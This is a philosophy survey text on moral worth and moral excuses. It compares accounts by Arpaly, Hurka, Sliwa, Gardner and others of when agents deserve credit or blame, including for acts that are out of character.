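Singh also describes Jack, a surgeon who sees a snake bite a stranger and cuts the wound because he is fascinated by draining venom. Jack plainly deserves no moral credit. In a second version, he has the same sort of interest in saving lives, but sees nothing morally significant in saving them. Singh thinks he still deserves no more credit for doing right, although we should prefer this motive to the other. The claim about credit is less convincing here, because a man who wants strangers to live, for its own sake, already has much of what we look for in a good person, and it isn't obvious that he also needs to think of saving lives as a moral matter.

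Singh's solution combines the two kinds of motive. An agent deserves credit if she acts on moral reasons because she takes them to be strong enough to make the act right. Her concern for rightness guides which reasons she acts on but is not itself one of those reasons. This handles the cases of Trudy and the hard truth well, but it seems to set too high a standard for the woman with the groceries, who may only have noticed that an old man was struggling.

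In *The Goals of Moral Worth*, Howard thinks that many of the apparent counterexamples come from a mistake about what reasons are. Two people go to a stadium because the Cubs, a baseball team, are playing. One wants to see them win, and the other wants to see them lose. Similarly, the fact that a donation will help people in need can move both an altruist and an egoist who cares only about the pleasant tingle he gets from helping. If reasons are simply facts, the two donors act for the same good reason, so the matching view implies that both deserve praise.

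Howard proposes that a reason is a fact together with a goal. The altruist's reason combines the fact that the donation will help with the goal of helping, while the egoist's combines the same fact with the goal of feeling pleasure. Only the altruist's reason matches the moral reason. So Howard accepts that matching reasons are enough for moral worth and denies only that matching facts are enough. His account also distinguishes the two rescuers at the burning house, because only one of them cared about the child.

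Howard prefers this to Markovits's rule that only non-instrumental reasons count. If someone gives to Oxfam purely as a means of relieving hunger, her reason for giving is instrumental, but the gift clearly has moral worth. Markovits could answer that the donor is also relieving hunger, and does that for its own sake. Howard replies that if a freak storm sank the food at sea, the donor would relieve no hunger, but her gift would have just as much moral worth.

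### Blame and its motives

Most of the literature on moral worth is about right acts. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, look at the discredit agents deserve for wrong acts, which they call *moral counterworth*. They suggest that our judgements about counterworth may be more reliable than those about worth. As the philosopher Susan Wolf pointed out, undeserved blame is an injustice, while undeserved praise is usually harmless, so we have had more reason to be careful about blame.

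Tal and Tierney describe three people who each reveal a friend's embarrassing secret at a party, knowing that it is wrong. Cecile does not want to do wrong, but gives in to the temptation to be the centre of attention. Sebastian does not want to do wrong, but gives in to a desire to humiliate his friend. Isabelle wants attention, like Cecile, but also wants to do wrong. Tal and Tierney judge Sebastian and Isabelle much more blameworthy than Cecile. Sebastian differs from Cecile in what attracts him to the act, and Isabelle differs from Cecile in her attitude to its wrongness. Tal and Tierney conclude that both kinds of motive can affect blame, and therefore praise.

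Tal and Tierney respond to the objection that Sebastian and Isabelle did nothing worse than Cecile did and only have worse characters. They reply that the stories tell us too little about anyone's traits for this to explain our verdicts, and that our verdicts would stay the same if we learned that the three had had similar records and characters until that moment. They add that Arpaly's own definition of ill will seems to cover Isabelle, because "it would be wrong" is a reason that by its nature conflicts with morality.

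The argument about blame is persuasive, but the step from blame to praise is weaker, because the two are not exact opposites. The grocer earns no credit for doing the right thing from a morally neutral motive, but Jeanne is to blame for doing the wrong thing from one. On Markovits's thesis, praise requires the agent's motives to match the reasons that make the act right. If blame likewise required motives to match what makes the act wrong, Cecile would escape blame, since the hurt it will cause is not her reason for revealing the secret. So we could blame Isabelle more for wanting to do wrong and still doubt that wanting to do right adds anything to a kind act. Anna's refusal to lend money is better evidence that it sometimes does.

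### From the act to the agent

If someone does right for the right reasons, we learn that she cares at least a little about something that matters morally. We don't learn how much she cares, as Arpaly shows with three donors. One cares so much about other people that she would go on helping them through a severe depression. Another helps as long as no serious troubles are on her mind. The last is still in bed on a Sunday morning when a charity calls, and she thinks "Oh, why not?" and gives because her credit card is within reach. All three act for moral reasons, but Arpaly praises the first most and the last hardly at all, because their concern differs in depth.

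Arpaly treats concern as a kind of desire, and the more someone wants a thing, the more it takes to stop her from pursuing it. When helping is easy, a weak desire to help produces the same conduct as a strong one, so it takes hard conditions to tell them apart. A moral failure, by contrast, shows more indifference when acting well is easy. It takes little indifference to be uncharitable in the middle of grief, but a lot to be uncharitable when everything is going well. Hiding Jews from the Nazis may have been a duty, but it took such rare concern that people who failed to do it showed hardly any indifference.

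It also matters why an act was hard. Kant described one philanthropist who helps others despite his own sorrow, and another who helps although he is cold by temperament. Both find helping hard. Arpaly thinks the first shows deep concern, because it moves him to help despite his grief. If the second is cold because he dislikes people, his concern is barely enough to move him even in good times, and his struggle is a sign of how little he cares. But she allows that someone may seem cold for other reasons and may be making a praiseworthy effort to become a better person.

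Markovits's example of a dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger, but would not have done so if it had meant leaving his dog, suggests that we should not judge an act by what its agent would have done in other circumstances. But Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that we already have to consider those circumstances if praiseworthy acts must be right by more than accident.

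Arpaly avoids some of this difficulty by treating persistence under strain as a sign of deep concern rather than as what deep concern consists in. She also counts emotion, such as guilt at the thought of doing wrong, and attention as signs. A person who cares about others is more likely to notice that someone is upset, as a bird-lover is more likely to notice a bird on the roof. None of these signs is fully reliable. A thirsty woman, for example, may feel her desire for a soda more intensely than her love for her friends.

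A long series of good acts therefore shows less than it seems to, even if we know that the agent did every one of them for the right reasons. Someone who donates on twenty Sundays when giving is easy has shown that their concern is lasting, but not that it is deep. A deep concern can also be new. Arpaly imagines a teacher who has never cared about his students until he reads *Up the Down Staircase*, a novel about a school, and becomes truly devoted to them. A few months later, his devotion may be as deep as that of a colleague who has cared for decades. Our only reason to wait and see whether it lasted would be that we could not yet tell how deep it was.

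One act under pressure can change how we understand the acts before it. Arpaly discusses Hans Miklas, a naive young man in a novel by the German writer Klaus Mann. Miklas joins the Nazi party while it is still a fringe group, apparently in large part because he wants social justice and hates corruption. When Hitler comes to power, Miklas gains promotion and respect, but he sees that injustice and corruption have grown worse. He denounces the regime in public, knowing that this will destroy him. Arpaly takes this as confirmation that a real concern for justice had been among his motives from the start, mixed with frustration and hatred. His years of loyal membership could not have shown this, because someone who cared nothing for justice could have behaved the same way.

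## When an act is out of character

Miklas's denunciation of the Nazis fits a concern for justice that he seems to have had all along. Other good acts fit nothing in the agent's past, and the dispositional and reasons accounts differ on how to judge them. Philosophers have argued about such acts mostly through a few examples.

Hurka imagines a previously timid soldier who throws himself on a grenade because he cares more about saving his comrades than about his own life. In *A third method of ethics?*, Crisp (2015) describes two gangsters, Ronnie and Reggie, who are equally ready to kill and torture. Each comes across someone whose life is in danger. Reggie does nothing, as usual. Ronnie feels sorry for the person he finds, perhaps because her perfume reminds him of an old girlfriend, and helps her. Crisp doesn't think Ronnie would have deserved more praise if he had been disposed to do this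 sort of thing. Markovits describes a dog-lover who rescues strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him.

On Aristotle's view, the soldier's act is not brave, because it doesn't come from a firm character. It still earns credit under the Coincident Reasons Thesis, because he was moved by what made it right.

The dog-lover's case is slightly different because nothing in the story makes the rescue unusual for him. He might save strangers every summer, provided the dog is safe. Markovits suggests that his willingness to leave them shows too much concern for the dog rather than too little for the strangers. That seems right, since most of us would not think less of a rescuer who would have left the strangers to save his own child.

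### Hurka's argument

Hurka defends what he calls the *occurrent-state view*, on which words like "brave" and "generous" apply first to particular acts, desires and feelings, and a brave person is someone disposed to have brave ones. The twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross held a version of this view. He thought an act was virtuous if the agent did it from a desire to do his duty, to bring about something good, or to give someone else pleasure or spare them pain. Aristotle held the *dispositional view*, on which these words apply first to a person's dispositions, and then to the acts, desires and feelings that come from them.

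Hurka's first premise is that we praise people for an act without requiring it to be in character. If a friend stops to give $20 to a homeless person, apparently out of concern for her, we say "That was generous of you", and we don't add "provided that you do this regularly". We do care about the motive, since we would take the compliment back if we learned that the friend was trying to impress us. Similarly, if a man threw himself on a grenade to save others, no military committee would refuse him a medal on the grounds that the act might have been out of character.

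Hurka thinks that when we judge whether an act was generous, we don't treat the person's conduct at other times as relevant. We can say "That was uncharacteristically generous of you" without contradicting ourselves. This counts against the view that we are praising a trait and that one generous act is enough evidence of it, because on that view we should treat the person's other conduct as relevant too.

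This is good evidence about ordinary speech, but ordinary speech could be wrong, so Hurka needs a second premise, about value. He asks us to compare two acts done from the same motive at the same strength, only one of which comes from a stable trait. The trait has value of its own. It will lead to many more good acts, and Ross thought that an unselfish person's state of mind was better than a selfish person's even when neither was doing anything. But Hurka sees no reason to think that either act, considered apart from the trait, is better or deserves more praise than the other.

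Anyone who rejects the second premise has to say what a trait adds to the act itself, and the obvious answer is depth. Someone who helps a homeless person but has never done so before is probably responding to something trivial, such as the look on this particular person's face, or acting on a whim that a moderately strong contrary impulse would have overcome. If so, the two acts in Hurka's comparison will hardly ever have equally strong motives.

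Hurka has two answers. First, a motive can be deep without being stable, as with Arpaly's newly devoted teacher. The timid soldier's motive is also new, but it is strong enough to overcome his fear of death. Second, critics who raise the objection use the trait only as evidence of how strong the motive was when the person acted, so they concede that the motive's strength is what matters. A critic could define "deep" so that only lasting motives count, but that would assume the conclusion.

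The answer about evidence is the better of the two, because it would work even if no timid man had ever thrown himself on a grenade. But the objection weakens the gangster example. Crisp says that Ronnie finds it easy to help, so his pity may have been no stronger than the goodwill of Arpaly's donor who gives because her credit card is within reach. Ronnie may therefore deserve only a little credit, even if his career in crime doesn't count against him.

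In *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, Fearnley (2022) proposes measuring the depth of a motive by asking whether the agent would still have done right, for the same reasons, if things had been slightly different. Kirke gives a £500 bonus to UNICEF. If he would have kept the money had he been hungry or forgotten his bank login, he deserves little credit, because his gift depended so much on luck. His colleague Lola gives her bonus away on an uncharacteristic urge to relieve suffering. Fearnley thinks Lola's generally poor character makes no difference to the credit she deserves, so the test is meant to measure the motive behind an act rather than the agent's character.

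The test is easy to misapply to Ronnie. We could ask whether he would have helped without the perfume, or whether he would have kept helping if it had started to rain. The perfume explains why he felt pity at all, but whether he would have kept helping in the rain indicates how much pity he felt, which seems to matter more to how much we should praise him.

### Replies from the defenders of character

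The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse questions whether someone like Ronnie could have a good motive. She considers people who do terrible things without a qualm but occasionally do something that looks splendid, and asks how we can credit anyone "so vile" with something as noble as moral motivation. Ali (2020) quotes the passage in *Manifestations of Virtue* but points out that Hursthouse is not committed to the view that such people can never act well.

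Her doubt is sensible as advice about evidence. If we heard that a heartless man had gone out of his way to help a stranger, we should wonder what he was after. But her doubt is much less convincing as a claim about what is possible, because people are often cruel to some and tender to others. Ronnie deserves some credit if he helped the woman because he was sorry for her, even if he had no noble sense of duty.

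Cokelet, in *Dispositional Character, and the Value of Acts*, concedes more to Hurka, accepting that if character means reliable traits, the soldier is a good counterexample to the view that character affects the value of acts. But he proposes that character consists mainly of what a person values. On this view, if the soldier thinks his own life is nearly worthless and would risk it for almost anything, his act is less courageous than the same act by someone who values their own life properly, even if both want to save their comrades.

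That judgement seems correct, but we may not need to appeal to character to explain it. Cokelet gives a parallel example of a woman who gives $20 to a homeless person after joining a cult that has taught her to dislike having money. Ali replies that her motive for this gift already explains why we admire it less, since she doesn't think she is giving up anything worth having. We can say the same about a soldier who thinks they have little to lose.

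Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, think Hurka has attacked the wrong target because he assumes that calling someone brave means saying they have a firm, unchanging disposition. They call this a *monolithic* conception of character. They prefer the view in the essays of Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French writer, who found himself bashful and insolent, lying and truthful, depending on which way he turned. He observed that the same man may charge bravely into a breach in the enemy's walls and later be distraught over a lawsuit. If traits can be this inconsistent, even one generous act can show some generosity in a person.

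Luvisotto and Roessler support this by reversing Hurka's medal committee example. Suppose the soldier survives, and the committee gives him his medal but adds, for the record, that it does not mean to imply he is a brave man. This would be about as odd as refusing the medal. The soldier will presumably feel good about who he is as well as what he did.

They are right about the committee, but they have lowered the standard for having a trait so far that Hurka could accept most of what they say. They allow that the soldier's streak of bravery may be new and not very robust, and they think it can also be short-lived. If so, saying that his act came from a brave streak adds little to saying that he had a brave motive.

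Their further argument resembles Fileva's point about Abe and the wallet. When someone takes a job that pays more but involves more teaching, we may need to know that she is slightly greedy to understand why the money mattered more to her.

This works well for people who act in character but badly for the timid soldier, because what we knew about him would have led us to expect him to do the opposite. Perhaps he had changed without anyone noticing. Otherwise we can say only that he cared enormously about his comrades at that moment, which is what Hurka said.

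### Acting for a reason

Hurka and Crisp think a right act deserves full praise if it comes from the right occurrent motive. Ali raises another challenge to this view by asking what it takes for an act to come from a motive in the relevant sense.

Suppose people deserve credit for telling jokes when they do it to make others laugh. Alp wants to make you laugh. When he notices how badly he wants it, he gets nervous and blurts out a joke that he thinks is poor and had resolved never to repeat. His desire to make you laugh caused him to tell the joke, but only by making him nervous. Telling it was more like a slip than an achievement, so he doesn't earn the credit.

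The problem can arise even when the person is not nervous. Caligula also tells a joke, calmly, to make a man laugh. But he wants this only because he knows that laughing will cause the man terrible pain.

Hurka could exclude Caligula by requiring that the agent want the good result for its own sake and be aware of that desire when deciding. Ali answers that this would also exclude Huckleberry Finn, who does not realise that he wants to respect Jim as a person. We also cannot rely on what agents believe about their own reasons, because they may be sincerely mistaken, like Fileva's power-loving candidate.

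Ali concludes that we can tell Caligula apart from a well-meaning joker only by their dispositions. Caligula is disposed to tell the joke when it will hurt the listener, and the well-meaning joker is disposed to tell it when it will amuse the listener. So an occurrent motive that earns an agent credit must include some facts about what the agent would do in other circumstances, as well as the thought or desire that sets off the act.

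This part of the argument seems to succeed, but the dispositions it requires can be very brief. The soldier presumably would not have jumped if the grenade had landed where it could hurt nobody. This fact about his dispositions shows that he jumped for his comrades' sake, but it need only have been true of him for a few seconds. Cokelet similarly allows that someone might value a thing only for a moment, but thinks that person must, at that moment, be disposed to protect it and to be sad at the prospect of losing it. Hurka can accept all this, because he denied only that a brave act has to come from a *stable* disposition.

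Ali then tries to restore virtue's role in explaining praise. The disposition behind the soldier's act falls short of full bravery, as countless others do, but Ali argues that this one earns the soldier praise because it resembles virtue in some important respect. The soldier may have had the virtue briefly, Ronnie may have the beginnings of it, and the dog-lover may have nearly mastered it. On this account all three can still deserve full praise, so Ali's disagreement with Hurka and Crisp is about why they deserve it.

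Hurka's side has a simpler answer. The disposition that matters is whichever one a person must have to be acting for the reason in question. The same problem arises outside questions of virtue. If a man is walking to the shop to buy a hammer, rather than for the exercise, this is presumably because he would turn back if he remembered that he had one at home. We can see this without comparing him with an ideal buyer of hammers. And once we know that the soldier jumped to save his comrades, the danger to their lives explains why his reason was a good one. Ali has shown that motives involve dispositions, but not that we need the idea of a virtuous person to explain why some motives deserve praise.

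### Credit for the act and trust in the person

Cokelet's best example is a father called Randy, who goes to his son's football match to support him and feels love and pride as he watches. But Randy doesn't generally value his son very much. If his friends had invited him to a bar to get drunk, he would have gone with them instead and felt no guilt. Cokelet thinks Randy's coming to the match means less, and deserves less praise, than it would if he were a good father. The son might say that his dad is enthusiastic today but will be back to normal tomorrow.

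Ali replies that this is a special kind of act. Much of the point of coming to the match, as of renewing wedding vows, is to express a lasting commitment, so it loses much of its value without one. The example doesn't show that pulling a stranger out of a river also loses value when the rescuer has no lasting commitment.

We can also separate the visit's value to the son from the credit Randy deserves for it. A boy wants a father who will come again, and one visit doesn't give him that. But if Randy came out of love, it would be unfair to treat the visit as a fake. The invitation to the bar complicates this because it suggests that his love was weak even on the day. If he would instead have turned his friends down that afternoon and lost interest only the following week, his son would still have good reason to be disappointed, but it would be much harder to see why Randy deserves less praise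 for the visit.

Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) draw a related distinction between two meanings of saying that someone did right by no accident. We might mean that it was no accident that her motive led to a right act, or that it was no accident that *she* did the right thing. The soldier meets the first standard, because a desire to save his comrades is closely connected with what made his act right. He may fail the second if he would have dived for cover on most other days.

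Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, thinks that what people would have done affects how much praise they deserve, though less than what they actually did. Suppose Xavier and Yves both rescue a drowning toddler from the same motives. Xavier would have done the same in every similar situation, but Yves would not have in any of them. Sorensen expects us to think that Xavier deserves more praise. In another version, the rescue is so dangerous that neither man attempts it, and Sorensen still expects us to rank Xavier higher.

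Most people probably would. But in the second version neither man has done anything praiseworthy, which suggests that we are comparing the men and not their acts. Yves is also strange in the first version. If he would not have rescued the child in any other similar situation, Ali's argument gives us reason to doubt that he acted because the child was in danger. Sorensen recognises that some readers will find Yves hard to imagine, and allows that Yves might also rescue the child in a few other situations.

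Another of Sorensen's examples works the other way. Trees block Veronica's and Wendy's view of a drowning toddler, and either would attempt a rescue if she saw what was happening. The wind happens to move the branches so that only Veronica sees, and she goes in. Sorensen thinks Veronica deserves more praise than Wendy, even if the toddler turns out to be a large doll. Yet nobody choosing a babysitter would have reason to prefer her, because the two are equally good people as far as the story goes.

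Hurka's soldier can therefore fully deserve his medal without having shown that he is reliably brave. The committee doesn't need to know whether he would be brave again, but if he survives, an officer who needs someone to hold a bridge next month does. The officer has learned that the soldier is capable of great courage, which nobody knew before, but not whether he will show it at the bridge.

### One bad act

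Hurka applies his view to bad acts as well. If we see a man kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it, we call this vicious without asking whether he makes a habit of it. Luvisotto and Roessler suppose instead that we know the man and have never seen any viciousness in him. They think we would then be puzzled and would hold off judging. We might ask whether the dog had frightened him, whether he was in a normal state of mind, and whether we knew him as well as we thought.

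They take our puzzlement to show that we don't judge acts separately from character. But we would ask the first two questions mainly to find out why he kicked the dog. His years of kindness are evidence that we misread his motive, just as Ronnie's years of cruelty are a reason to examine his pity more closely. If he was calm and unprovoked, and simply enjoyed hurting the dog, the kick was as vicious as a habitual dog-kicker's. Tal and Tierney's verdict on Sebastian, who revealed a secret to humiliate his friend, supports this because it did not depend on Sebastian's record.

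Ali's point about causes also applies here. A man might be so horrified to notice that he wants to kick a dog that he stumbles and hits it with his boot. His desire to kick the dog caused the blow, but he did not kick it for pleasure, and he deserves none of the blame a sadist would.

A generally kind man may deserve less blame for a kick if his kindness influenced him at the time, for instance by making him feel disgusted with himself and pull back. If his kindness had no influence, it's hard to see how it makes the kick any better, although people often offer "it was out of character" as an excuse.

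It would still be unfair to call him a cruel man because of one kick. But his friends can no longer say he has no cruelty in him, and a neighbour planning to leave her dog with him for a fortnight would be sensible to ask someone else.

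## Whether an excuse clears the agent's character

People who want less blame for something they did may say that it was out of character, that they were exhausted or frightened, or that they didn't know. Whether we can learn what the person is like from any of this depends on what an excuse is.

In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin distinguished excuses from justifications. Sliwa (2020) quotes his example of a man who drops a tea-tray in *Excuse without Exculpation*. The man offers a justification if he says an emotional storm was about to break out, because he is claiming that dropping the tray was the right thing to do. He offers an excuse if he says there was a wasp, because he admits that dropping it was a bad thing to do but asks us not to hold it fully against him.

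Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) distinguished pleas about an act from pleas about the agent. "He didn't realise" gives us a reason not to resent this particular injury, but we still treat him as someone we can argue with and be angry at. "He's only a child" suggests that we shouldn't resent him at all, and should think instead about how to manage, train or treat him. Philosophers now call the second sort of plea an *exemption*.

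Strawson put "he has been under very great strain" in the same group as post-hypnotic suggestion. *The Power of Excuses* (Sliwa, 2019) treats strain as an excuse, which seems better, because tired and stressed people still have obligations. By contrast, we don't expect someone in a psychotic episode to keep a secret, so if she gives one away, she causes harm but does nothing wrong.

Gardner discusses women who killed violent partners. Under English law when he wrote, they could plead either provocation or diminished responsibility, and either plea, if it succeeded, reduced murder to manslaughter. But diminished responsibility is an exemption, and a woman who pleaded it had to say that her reaction made no rational sense. Gardner thinks any self-respecting person would rather give an intelligible account of what she did.

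### Whether the agent broke an obligation

Jay Wallace thinks an excuse shows that the agent didn't break a moral obligation after all. On his view, obligations govern choices. Someone who treads on your hand by accident never chose to hurt you, so they did nothing that morality forbids. This explains why it would be a mistake to blame them.

Wallace describes a person who lies under threat as choosing to lie rather than suffer, and holds that the person has an excuse if morality permits that choice. Sliwa objects that this would be a justification rather than an excuse. If a man threatens to kill your child unless you compliment his hideous sweater, you should compliment it, and you need no excuse for the lie.

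Sliwa's harder case is a witness who gives false testimony because police threats have frightened her, and so sends an innocent person to prison. The threats are serious, but less serious than years in prison, so she ought to have refused. Many of us would still blame her less than someone who lied for money. Wallace's account can't allow for this difference in blame, because the witness chose to do something that morality forbids.

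Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?*, similarly complains that on this account excused wrongs are only apparent wrongs. She mentions a child who bullies another child after his parents mistreat him, and a prisoner who brutalises another to avoid looking weak. Both act intentionally and with disregard for the victim, yet we may feel they deserve less blame than others who do the same things. Kelly thinks fairness and compassion temper blame in such cases. If she is right, an excuse can reduce blame even when something was wrong with the agent's motives.

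When we promise to do something, we commit to more than choosing to do it. This is a problem for a defender of Wallace who insists that morality governs only the will. As Sliwa points out, a parent who promised only to *choose* to pick up the child from nursery would not reassure anyone. She also compares two people whose housemate accuses them of breaking a favourite mug. One never touched it and owes nothing, while the other let it slip from a soapy hand and owes at least an apology. Wallace could say that this is like owing rent, a debt that involves no fault. That might explain why someone owes the cost of a new mug, but it's harder to see why anyone should apologise for an act that broke no obligation.

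### Whether the act showed a defect of character

On an account that goes back to Hume, an act is excused when it was wrong but did not reflect a defect of character. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the modern version. It distinguishes excuses from justifications, and it explains why we might think an exhausted person was "not properly herself".

This view seems to excuse too much. If you betray my secret, being generally discreet is not enough to excuse you. I want to know what was going on when you told it. Gardner would add that the betrayal is a small part of your character, since he thinks that such acts make up our traits.

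Holly Smith repairs the view by looking at the motive for the act in question. On her version, an excuse blocks the inference from a wrongful act to a reprehensible motive. Sliwa thinks this fails because someone with a reprehensible motive can still have an excuse, and someone without one can lack an excuse. Sara, provoked by a colleague's obnoxious remark, pours her coffee into his lap to scald him. Her motive is reprehensible, but the provocation may still give her some excuse. A student who cheats in a test so as not to disappoint her parents has no excuse, even though her motive isn't reprehensible.

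Smith could answer that the student's motives as a whole were bad, because she cared too little about honesty. That seems true, but it changes the account. An excuse would then have to show that the agent cared enough about the right things, not just that she had no nasty motive.

### Whether the agent met the standard

Gardner also connects excuses with character, but he thinks it is backwards to ask whether an act was typical of the agent. We expect a spiteful man to act spitefully, but that doesn't excuse him. On Gardner's account, someone has an excuse if they showed as much courage, loyalty or self-restraint as we are entitled to expect from a person in their situation.

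Gardner imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint on a day when the intelligence services expect a terrorist attack. A motorist reaches for her documents. The soldier thinks she is going for a gun, panics, and kills her with one shot. Gardner thinks we should judge the soldier by how calm his role requires him to be, rather than by how calm such an inexperienced man was capable of being. If "I've always been a bit of a panicker" is no excuse, then neither is a limited capacity for keeping calm, because he should have had a greater one. Soldiers should be more level-headed than most people, although a recruit need not match his sergeant, because the role changes with rank and training.

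This account explains why some emotions excuse and others don't, which the other accounts mostly don't address. Greed and envy can overwhelm people as fear can, but nobody accepts them as excuses. Gardner can say that the soldier's fear was reasonable and a thief's greed is not.

Gardner (2009), in *The Logic of Excuses and the Rationality of Emotions*, argues that a reasonable emotion can lead to an unreasonable act. This answers the objection that someone who reacted reasonably needs no excuse because what they did was justified. Gardner borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Adams. An art lover is so absorbed in Chartres cathedral that he stays too long, misses his dinner and has to drive for hours at night. He should have left earlier, but he would have done so only if he had cared less about the cathedral, and then he would have enjoyed the whole day less. His enthusiasm was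 reasonable even though some of what it led him to do was not. Similarly, a soldier expecting an attack should be afraid, and the fear that keeps him alert may also make him shoot too soon.

Sliwa's best objection is about tiredness. A parent who has been up all night with a teething baby shouts at her toddler. We accept her tiredness as an excuse, but tiredness, like nausea or a headache, is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Gardner could reply that we should ask instead whether she showed as much patience as a parent should after a night like that. This seems right, but it makes the standard depend on how much patience a sleepless person can manage, which is close to the allowance for limited capacity that he refused to make for the soldier.

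### Whether something thwarted a good intention

Sliwa's own account concerns the agent's *present-directed intentions*, the plans that guide what someone is doing at the time. You can go for a run while wanting to stay at your desk and work, but not while intending to stay there. So when we see the student cheating, we can normally infer that she had no intention to be honest, though not that she had no desire to be. An excuse blocks this inference by showing that something other than the lack of a morally adequate intention explains the wrong.

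Often the excuse is ignorance or clumsiness, as when Jones stirs poison into Smith's tea with every reason to think it is sugar. In other cases it is loss of self-control, which Sliwa distinguishes from weakness of will. Austin described helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, giving in to temptation calmly and "even with finesse". A weak-willed person drops his good intention and acts on a new one, while someone who loses self-control keeps her good intention but for the moment can't act on it. Behaviour sometimes shows the difference. For example, a man who puts on gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints before he picks up a hammer has not lost control.

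The account uses one idea to explain why ignorance, accidents and exhaustion can excuse, and why weakness of will does not. But it relies on a distinction that is hard to apply. The tired parent would probably not have shouted in public, which suggests that she could have controlled herself. Sliwa replies that how much effort we can make depends on our circumstances, and that at home, alone and without sleep, the parent may have been unable to make more. That is possible, but no one, including the parent, may be able to tell.

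Carelessness is a further problem. Sliwa says Jones has no excuse if he took the packet from the bathroom closet and didn't check the label, because his ignorance then reflects the lack of an intention to be careful. But the carelessness may have come long before the act. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who slips out of a training session to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. She misses the method for resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant from a pool and uses the adult method, and the infant dies.

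Anne's intention at the poolside could hardly have been better. Holly Smith concludes that Anne is to blame for leaving the training session but not for failing to save the infant. Goodrich thinks she is somewhat to blame for both, and most people would probably agree with him. Sliwa can agree, but only by looking back to the training session, and that is hard to reconcile with her claim that excuses concern the agent's motivation at the moment of action.

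### Whether the agent cared

Morgan (2025), in *The Power of Care*, objects that people can have an excuse even when their intention was neutral or bad. For example, a guest who knocks over a candle while reaching for the salt has an excuse, though the intention was neutral. A teenager who breaks a promise to her parents by sneaking out of the house may tread on the cat in the dark. Her intention was bad, but she has a good excuse for hurting the cat.

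Morgan holds that an excuse shows that the agent cared as they ought. The teenager may be fond of the cat but not have seen it. This view is close to Arpaly's idea of good will, and it also gives a natural reading of Kant's grocer. If he undercharges someone by mistake, we can see that he meant no harm without knowing whether he intended to be fair.

Sliwa could try to fix her account by asking only whether the agent's intention *towards the cat* was adequate. But the teenager was not thinking about the cat, so it is odd to say she had an intention about it. It is much less odd to say she cared about it, since we care about many things we aren't thinking of.

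People who care sometimes act badly anyway, which is a problem for Morgan. Suppose someone loves her friend but tells the friend's secret to get attention. Morgan could say that the gossip would have kept quiet if she had cared as much as she ought. But someone could say the same of the tired parent. To excuse the parent and not the gossip, Morgan needs a way to tell a failure of care from a failure of control, and Sliwa's distinction between snapping and giving in is the obvious candidate.

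### Four cases

None of these philosophers discusses all four cases below, so several verdicts are only what their accounts seem to imply. In the first case, a usually discreet person tells a friend's secret, and we don't know why.

| What an excuse shows | The secret | False testimony | The coffee | The soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No broken obligation (Wallace) | No excuse: the friend chose to tell | No excuse: morality forbids that choice | No excuse: Sara chose to throw it | Excuse if his mistake was reasonable, since he chose only to defend himself |
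| No defect of character (Hume, Brandt) | Excuse if the friend really is discreet | Excuse if the lie came from pressure and not from a dishonest or timid character | Excuse if Sara is normally even-tempered | Excuse unless he is prone to panic |
| The agent met the standard (Gardner) | No excuse: friends owe more loyalty | Excuse only if she showed the fortitude a witness should | Excuse only if her anger was reasonable and she showed enough restraint | Excuse only if he was as calm as a soldier of his rank and training should be |
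| A thwarted good intention (Sliwa) | No excuse unless, say, the friend thought everyone knew | Excuse if she broke down, but not if she coolly weighed the risks | Excuse if she lost control through no fault of her own | Excuse if neither the mistake nor the panic came from negligence |
| Proper care (Morgan) | No excuse unless something other than a lack of care explains it | Excuse if she cared about the innocent person and terror overcame her | Doubtful, since she wanted to hurt him | Excuse if he cared about motorists' lives and misread what he saw |

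The case of the betrayed secret is the clearest one against the character account, which excuses the betrayal because of the agent's good record, even though nothing about the betrayal itself makes it any better. The false testimony case counts against Wallace's account, which denies the witness an excuse even though the police interrogation does make the act less blameworthy. The coffee case is harder to judge, but Sara seems to deserve some excuse, though less than the witness, partly because a colleague's remark is much easier to walk away from than an interrogation.

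In the soldier's case, Gardner asks whether he is fit for the job, while the others ask mostly about his character. Gardner thinks that for our acts to reflect badly on us is just for them to show that we are unfit for our role. But an act can show that someone is unfit for a role without reflecting badly on him as a person. If the army put a barely trained recruit on its most dangerous checkpoint and he panicked, his commanding officer would have to move him, but we might still hesitate to think worse of him as a person.

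### Not knowing that it was wrong

The soldier was wrong about a fact. People also make mistakes about morality, and philosophers disagree about whether those mistakes excuse what they do. Gideon Rosen describes a slaveholder in the ancient world who knows that slaves are human beings like himself but believes, as everyone around him does, that owning them is permissible. If he has been neither negligent nor reckless in forming this belief, Rosen thinks it would be a mistake to blame him.

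Elizabeth Harman replies with the case of Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. Max knows they are innocent, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy. She even thinks his ignorance makes things worse, because someone who knowingly does wrong at least recognises the reasons against it, while Max neither recognises them nor acts on them. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder similarly blame an ancient Roman who enjoys watching people thrown to the lions, even if nobody has ever told him this is wrong.

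Sliwa thinks both sides wrongly assume that an excuse either removes all blame or isn't an excuse. A debilitating migraine is a better excuse for missing a friend's birthday party than a slight headache. She measures blame by a wrong's *normative footprint*, meaning the changes it makes to what people owe each other and are entitled to feel. For example, the wrongdoer may owe an apology or compensation, the victim may be entitled to anger, and a friend may be entitled to withdraw her trust. A stronger excuse makes this footprint smaller.

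She also distrusts examples about slaveholders and gangsters. Psychologists have found that people struggle to set aside what they know when they think about someone who doesn't know it. When we blame Max, we may not believe that he is really ignorant.

Sliwa therefore compares versions of a more ordinary case. A journalist is going to a dangerous region and can't decide whether it would be wrong to mislead her anxious family about the trip. She asks a friend with good judgement. In the first version, the friend mistakenly tells her it is permissible, and she misleads them. In the second, the friend correctly tells her it is wrong, and she does it anyway. Her family would be entitled to feel more betrayed in the second version, so moral ignorance can reduce blame. In a third version, someone slips her a drug, and she deceives her family during a psychotic episode. Her family could reasonably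 expect an apology in the first version but not in this one, so moral ignorance does not remove blame altogether.

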